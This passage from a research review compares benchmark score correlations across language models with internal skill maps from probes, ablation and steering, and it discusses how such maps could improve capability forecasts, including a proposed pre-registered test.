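| A and B help each other develop | Yes | No | Yes |

The evidence so far doesn't single out one row. Kearns found that most of the correlation between tasks remained after removing the effect of model size. This counts against size as the only cause, but size is only one part of training scale. Han and colleagues found that interfering with one domain's neurons lowered performance in other domains by only 2.5 points on average. This fits separate mechanisms better than one dominant shared mechanism, although a model with backup mechanisms could also show small losses.

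### The same puzzles in two studies

BIG-Bench Hard offers a chance to compare the two kinds of evidence. Mehrafarin and Konstas used 18 of the 19 tasks that Kearns analysed, if we count the different sizes of a puzzle as one task. These 18 tasks form 153 pairs. The pairs with the highest and lowest correlations in Kearns's data show how differently the studies can treat the same tasks:

| Pair | Correlation of scores across models | Reasoning types in the probe study | Mean transfer between such types in Llama 3.1 8B |
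|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table and coloured objects | 0.93 | Logical; temporal and state tracking | Between 0.62 and 0.75 |
| Sports understanding and Web of Lies | 0.11 | Causal and commonsense; logical | Between 0.62 and 0.75 |

The transfer figures are averages over whole reasoning types, so individual pairs could lie outside this range. Still, nothing about the reasoning types suggests that one of these pairs would be almost perfectly correlated and the other almost uncorrelated.

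Web of Lies, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, suggests one reason for the mismatch. The probes read activations from step-by-step reasoning, but the leaderboard behind Kearns's data didn't let models write out their reasoning. It took the answer option to which a model gave the highest probability. Llama 3.1 8B got 92% of these yes-or-no puzzles right when it reasoned step by step, but 51% when it answered directly, which is about what guessing would give. If most models on the leaderboard were also guessing, their scores would be mostly noise and could not correlate strongly with anything.

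The two studies group object counting differently. In the probe study, it is one of the three arithmetic tasks that were separate from the others in Llama. In Kearns's analysis, it belongs to the same factor as penguins in a table, date understanding, Boolean expressions and movie recommendations. The answer format may explain part of the difference, because Mehrafarin and Konstas asked for a number, while the leaderboard task was multiple choice with 19 options.

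The factors match the reasoning types hardly better than chance, apart from a small factor that combines temporal sequences with tracking shuffled objects. Within the shared set, the tasks that Kearns highlights for the three main factors form 17 pairs that share a factor. Three of these pairs (18%) also share a reasoning type, compared with 22 (14%) of all 153 pairs. This count is only an illustration, since it uses a few prominent tasks and compares factors with human labels, not with individual transfer scores. Comparing the two full matrices for all 153 pairs would be more informative, but the differences in format and prompting would remain.

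### A comparison with psychological scales

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) made a direct comparison of this kind in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, but for psychological traits rather than skills. Their reference was the correlations between 16 questionnaire scales, such as loneliness, extraversion and satisfaction with life, across 272 Taiwanese students. They then tested whether 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 arranged the same traits in a similar way internally.

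For each scale, the researchers described a person with the highest possible answers on that scale and random answers on the others, then did the same with the lowest possible answers. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of description gave a direction for the trait. They calculated the cosine between every pair of directions and used a Mantel test to compare the resulting matrix with the students' correlations. The two matrices correlated at 0.66 in the version of Qwen 2.5 14B trained to follow instructions, 0.42 in the corresponding 7B model and 0.37 in Llama 3 8B. In the seven base models, the correlation was never above 0.14.

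Similar wording does not seem to explain the match. Controlling for how similar the scales' questions were in meaning lowered the match by less than 0.03 in every model. With the questionnaires' names removed, the match was still 0.48 in the 14B model, though this check was less precise because it used fewer random descriptions.

Base models may still contain information about the traits despite their low values. Hsu and colleagues also gave each model a student's answers to one questionnaire and used probes to predict that student's answers to others. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 14B, correlations between the predicted scores matched the students' correlations at 0.82, while the match for directions was only 0.13. A high match is easier to get with predicted scores, because the probes were trained on the students' own answers and could learn the correlations from them. But in another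 model, shuffling the activations greatly weakened the predicted correlations, so its activations did carry relevant information. One internal map of a model can therefore agree with an outside reference even when another map of the same model does not.

Steering gave weaker evidence. Hsu and colleagues pushed Llama 3 8B along each trait's direction, recorded how its answers changed on every scale, and subtracted the general source and target effects. The remaining pattern matched the students' correlations at 0.28. A second run with a different set of directions gave 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

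Even the match of 0.66 would not show that a model's skills should follow benchmark factors. Human-written text contains a lot of information about which traits go together, such as loneliness and low satisfaction with life, so a model can learn how people differ. There is no similar reason for a model's internal arrangement of arithmetic and translation to reflect how those abilities vary among other language models.

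### How to compare the maps directly

To compare the two maps directly, researchers need to build both from the same tasks, prompts and answer formats. They could choose 12 skills and write an easy and a hard version of each, in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. This gives 48 tasks and 1,128 pairs. In 72 of these pairs, both tasks test the same skill, so researchers can use them to check the internal map. If easy and hard arithmetic are no closer to each other than to other skills, the map is probably measuring difficulty or format.

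For the benchmark side, researchers would test a few hundred models released at about the same time, leaving out near-copies. They would then remove general ability from each correlation:

remaining correlation = (r − ab)/√((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between two tasks, and a and b are their loadings on the general factor. Suppose two pairs of tasks each have a correlation of 0.64. If the loadings in the first pair are both 0.8, the general factor explains the whole correlation. If the loadings in the second pair are 0.6 and 0.7, the remaining correlation is 0.39. To keep a pair's own scores from distorting the result, researchers should estimate the general factor from the other 46 tasks. They should also remove the effects of model size and training computation where these are known.

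The internal maps would come from transfer and ablation matrices built in about ten models from different families, with source and target effects then subtracted. The two matrices are worth keeping separate because probe transfer may match the benchmark factors through a shared confidence signal, even if ablation reveals no shared parts.

The comparison itself could then use a regression across pairs of different skills:

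internal similarity = b₀ + b₁ × remaining correlation + b₂ × same format + b₃ × difference in difficulty + b₄ × similarity of wording

The value of interest is b₁, which is positive if skills that rise and fall together across models are also closer together inside a model. To test whether b₁ is due to chance, researchers should shuffle the 12 skills, moving all four versions of each skill together. This keeps format and difficulty in place and avoids treating versions of the same skill as unrelated tasks.

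Noise limits how well the maps can agree. If two internal maps from different models correlate at 0.6, and two benchmark maps from separate halves of the models correlate at 0.5, the highest correlation we could expect between an internal map and a benchmark map is about √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then be fairly strong agreement, while a value near zero would be evidence that the maps differ.

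Agreement would still not show why the skills vary together. To test that, researchers could train a hundred copies of one base model on different mixtures of data, with the same amount of training for each. The copies would all have the same size and starting mechanisms, so neither could explain differences in their scores. If skills that shared neurons in the base model rose and fell together across the copies, and skills that didn't varied separately, shared neurons would be a plausible source of the benchmark factors.

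## What internal maps could add to capability forecasts

If internal maps show which skills belong together, they might help to predict what models will be able to do. A forecast can concern new questions, a new task, a model after fine-tuning or a future model. In each case, internal information is worth having only if it improves on cheaper methods:

| Forecast | What internal information could add | Cheaper methods to beat |
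|---|---|---|
| Same model, new questions | A probe's estimate of success on each question | Average accuracy on the task; a classifier that uses only the question's text |
| Same model, new task | Which familiar tasks the new one resembles | Scores on other benchmarks; a short trial |
| Same model after fine-tuning | Which other tasks use the parts that training will change | The average side effect of fine-tuning; a small training run |
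| Future model | Which abilities are likely to improve together | Trends over time; scaling laws based on scores |

### New questions for the same model

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a problem. The probes read activations at the tokens between the question and the answer. For most of the maths results, they sampled five answers and counted a success if the most common one was right.

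In Qwen2.5-Math 7B, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.80 on three maths datasets. A classifier that used only the words in the question scored 0.72, and one that used only its length scored 0.66. Across models and ways of choosing the answer, the probes scored 0.05 to 0.20 higher than the word classifier on maths.

The probes did worse when a model reasoned for longer. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. Some of this drop may be chance, because one of the three datasets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so a third of the average AUROC depends on how the probe ranked the two failures.

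A test on 2,975 school competition problems is more reliable. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. The word classifier's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the probe's advantage hardly changed. Success probably became harder to predict by any method, perhaps because five answers per question are too few to measure small differences between success rates near 100%.

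On coding problems, the probes' AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91 for models that solved 14% to 30% of the problems, but 0.67 to 0.71 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved 77% to 79%. The word classifier also scored above 0.8 for at least three of the models, so the wording of a coding problem alone reveals much about whether a weak model will solve it.

Even imperfect predictions can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to choose which of several models should answer each question in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and matched the best model's accuracy at about 70% lower cost.

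Choosing models in this way requires a probe for each model but no map of skills. A map could help when new questions come without answers, by showing which existing probe to reuse. However, trivia probes failed on word problems, so a reused probe may not work, and the researchers did not test transfer between maths and code. A reused probe can also rank questions well but overestimate the chance of success on each one, which would make the predicted accuracy too high.

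### A new task for the same model

The simplest way to predict a model's accuracy on a new task is to test it on a sample of the questions. A sample of 100 gives a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Placing the task on an internal map often takes as much data. A transfer matrix needs labelled examples from the new task, and attribution patching needs pairs of questions with known answers. Internal maps are therefore most attractive for tasks that are too slow, expensive or dangerous to run. Researchers could compare the activations for such a task's instructions with those for familiar tasks, but the comparison might reflect wording and format more than skill.

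Scores on other benchmarks are often enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table. Their method, BenchPress, converts each score to log-odds and approximates it using two numbers for the model (u₁ and u₂) and two for the benchmark (v₁ and v₂). Apart from constants,

log-odds of the score ≈ u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

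The method starts from rough values and finds the model numbers that best fit the known scores. It then holds those fixed and refits the benchmark numbers. It repeats both steps until the values settle, and can then estimate any missing score.

The median error on hidden scores was 4.6 points. In a test closer to real forecasting, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newly released models, using five known scores for each and a table from before its release, with a median error of 4.83 points. An internal map has little room to improve on this for a typical benchmark, since a change of testing software alone can shift a score by more than 5 points. But half of the errors were larger than the median, and the method needs other models' scores on the target benchmark. Every benchmark in this table had at least eight scores.

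Two factors gave the best predictions, but models may have more than two skills. Each additional factor requires estimating another 217 numbers, one for each model and one for each benchmark, and the table has only 2,604 scores to estimate them from, so the analysis could easily miss a real but narrow skill. Internal maps could help find such skills, for example by showing that two rarely used benchmarks depend on the same neurons.

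### The same model after fine-tuning

Benchmark scores are less helpful for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, treated fine-tuned models as separate families from their originals because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. In the Yi 1.5 models, chat training improved instruction following but had little effect on other skills. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, found that such training could improve or harm reasoning, depending on the model family.

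An internal map could suggest which tasks fine-tuning might harm. If fine-tuning on task A changes neurons that A shares with task B, B's score should change more than the score of a task that uses none of those neurons. Researchers would have to record these predictions before training and compare them with the results of a small trial run.

Steering might also give a preview of what training can bring out. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose the Master Key Hypothesis, which holds that capabilities correspond to directions that a linear map can carry from one model to another. They tested it on step-by-step reasoning:

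1. In a source model, they took the average activation for prompts that asked for reasoning and subtracted the average for prompts that asked only for an answer. In some cases, they used the main direction of variation in these differences instead.
2. They ran the source and target models on the same questions and fitted a linear map between the main directions of variation in their activations.
3. They used this map to convert the source's direction into one for the target, and added it at every layer while the target responded to a prompt that asked only for an answer.

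The results for two Gemma 2 models differed greatly. These are the average gains on three maths benchmarks, in percentage points over the base model with an answer-only prompt:

| Target | Steering | Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4 | 48.2 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.6 | 2.0 | 33.9 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the target already shows the ability weakly. However, a simple prompt revealed the same difference between the two models with much less effort. Steering would also have been a poor predictor of the 2B model's 33.9-point gain from post-training. Training may still produce an ability in a model that responds weakly to steering.

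Steering outperformed prompting alone in a second experiment, where every model was already prompted to reason step by step. The researchers took the difference between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 4B and transferred it to the base version of Qwen3 14B. This raised accuracy on one maths benchmark from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% of the post-trained 14B model. But the post-trained 4B model scored 75.6%, so the 14B model's lower scores may have had a cause other than a lack of ability.

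### Signs of an ability before it appears

Researchers could repeat probe and steering tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to look for an ability before it appears in the model's answers. Some results from earlier sections suggest this could work. For example, steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on multi-step arithmetic from zero to nearly half, and RoBERTa already contained most of what it needed for HANS before fine-tuning.

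Probes could also raise false alarms, since a probe could read information about digits even from an untrained image network. A useful sign would have to appear before the ability in several training runs and be absent from runs where the ability never develops.

Another approach is to fine-tune a small model and treat its gain as a sign of what larger models will do without fine-tuning. In Gemma 2, post-training gave the 2B model much of the maths ability that the 9B model showed with only a prompt. This fits the idea, but one pair of models is very little evidence.

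Both approaches have to beat forecasts that use no activations. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy at earlier checkpoints and its loss on individual tokens, which measures how badly it predicted each one. The network's mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped scaling law. Adding probe results to the same network would show whether activations provide any further predictive information.

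### Future models

Scaling laws predict how models improve with size and training. A common version is

loss ≈ E + A/s^α + B/t^β

where s is the number of parameters, t is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other values from existing models. But a lower loss doesn't translate directly into a particular benchmark score.

Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws in 2024 to predict benchmark scores. As Kearns explains, they used principal component analysis to reduce many scores to a few capability numbers, then related those numbers to performance on a new task. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that the method only works for a model that already exists and has scores on other benchmarks. It therefore forecasts how an existing model will perform on a new task, as BenchPress does.

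To predict models that don't exist yet, Maia Polo and colleagues assumed that size and training data affect a few underlying skills:

skill = family's efficiency + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ log s × log t

The efficiency term covers differences between model families, such as the quality of their training data, while the β values are the same for all families. Each benchmark score depends on a weighted sum of the skills. The researchers predicted the scores of larger models on 12 benchmarks after seeing only the smallest model in each family. The version with a few shared skills had errors similar to or lower than those of the version with a separate skill for each benchmark. Knowing which benchmarks move together therefore improved the forecasts only modestly.

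Cai and colleagues extended this approach to 285 models and estimated four skills, which improved at different rates. Maths depended more on the amount of training data (coefficient 0.77) than on model size (0.43), while common-sense reasoning depended more on model size (0.84) than on data (0.38). Two skills could therefore share many neurons and still improve at different rates when a developer changes the balance between data and size.

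They also calculated 95% prediction intervals for models they had left out, and nearly all the intervals contained the real scores. The intervals were wide for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Most of the width came from variation that the model's size, data and family did not explain, so more examples of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much. New information about each model, possibly from internal measurements, might narrow them more.

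### Recent errors and the pace of progress

Recent forecasts have often misjudged the pace of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some of his own. He had predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

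Todd attributes the early errors partly to doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and partly to misreading low scores. When progress is steady, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%.

A capability index shows how much the assumed pace matters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using the formula

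score = σ(a(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a determines how steeply scores rise, and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose a benchmark is one unit harder than the best model's current capability and a is 3. Its score would then depend heavily on the pace:

| Pace | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
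|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 units a year | 5% | 21% | 57% | 88% |
| 0.30 units a year | 5% | 11% | 23% | 43% |

A map of skills could not have helped Todd choose which row to use. Even if a map shows that two kinds of maths will improve together, a forecaster who expects progress to be slower than it is will underestimate both. Other forecasters judged the pace better without a map. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, although the same survey's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 points too low.

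A map might have helped with a different mistake. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open maths problem by December 2027, but reports that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026. The estimate was low partly because Todd expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Evidence that models use the same mechanisms for both would have been a reason to expect a smaller gap. However, no internal map in the studies discussed here covers research-level maths, and a pattern in earlier benchmark scores might also have been a reason to expect a smaller gap.

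### A decisive test

To find out whether an internal map improves forecasts, researchers could compare a factor model with and without the map on models that come out later. They could use the 48 tasks proposed in the previous section and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Fit a two-factor model to the scores of open models released before it, and build internal maps from about ten of them.
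2. Publish the forecasting formulas and all their settings before testing any new models.
3. For each open model released in the following year, reveal its scores on five tasks and forecast the other 43 with the factor model alone.
4. Repeat the forecasts with the internal map added, and compare the errors.

The map could enter the forecast through the new model's surprises, the differences between its five known scores and those the factor model predicted:

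new forecast for task j = factor forecast + c × (sum of similarity(j, k) × surprise on task k)

The sum covers the five known tasks, and researchers set c using the older models. Suppose c is 0.5 and the only surprise is an arithmetic score 8 points higher than expected. If arithmetic has a similarity of 0.6 to algebra and 0.1 to history on the map, the forecast rises by 2.4 points for algebra and 0.4 points for history.

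Any sensible measure of similarity might improve the forecast, so researchers should compare the internal map with strong alternatives. They should repeat the calculation with similarities based on the questions' wording, on human skill labels, and on the correlations that remain in earlier scores after removing the two factors. Shuffled versions of the internal map would show how much improvement to expect by chance. If the real map does no better than wording or past scores, it has no practical value for this forecast, even if it describes the model correctly.

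The errors of related models are not independent, so the comparison should treat each model family as one unit. Suppose the improvement from adding the map varies between families with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 30 families, the standard error of the average improvement would be about 0.27 points, so the comparison could detect a gain of a little over half a point.

A second version could leave out all scores for some tasks, including those of older models. A factor model cannot directly place such tasks, so a map is most likely to help here. The two benchmark numbers for a missing task could be estimated with a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers on the map. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work on an alternative that takes less work, in which language models predicted scores from written descriptions alone.

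A third version would reveal no scores for the new models, so it would forecast both structure and pace. Its baselines should include the latest score and simple trends. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that methods that account for evaluation dates predict later performance better than an average of all past scores.

All versions need the same questions, prompts and testing software. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast AI milestones that ran into benchmark versions with different scales, changing test procedures and records that rarely linked capabilities to computing resources. Such changes to a test could make a map appear to fail.

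### Access and change

Internal maps require access to activations or weights, which outsiders don't have for many leading models. The BenchPress table includes closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, because a score-based method needs only published results. For these models, outside researchers would have to use maps of open models and assume the closed ones are organised similarly.

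The evidence for that assumption is mixed. Neuron maps largely agreed across six open models, but some fine-tuning effects between visual tasks reversed in a larger version of the same model. Post-training can also change which probes transfer. The proposed test should therefore compare old maps with maps rebuilt for each new model, and report results separately for base and post-trained models. If only the rebuilt maps help, they could still improve predictions of how a finished model will perform on untested tasks, but they could not forecast a model's skills before it is trained.

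Developers can inspect their own models, including checkpoints, but they can also run most benchmarks on them directly. An internal map would therefore be most useful to them for tests that take weeks or can't be run safely. Those tests also have the fewest past results to check the map's forecasts against.
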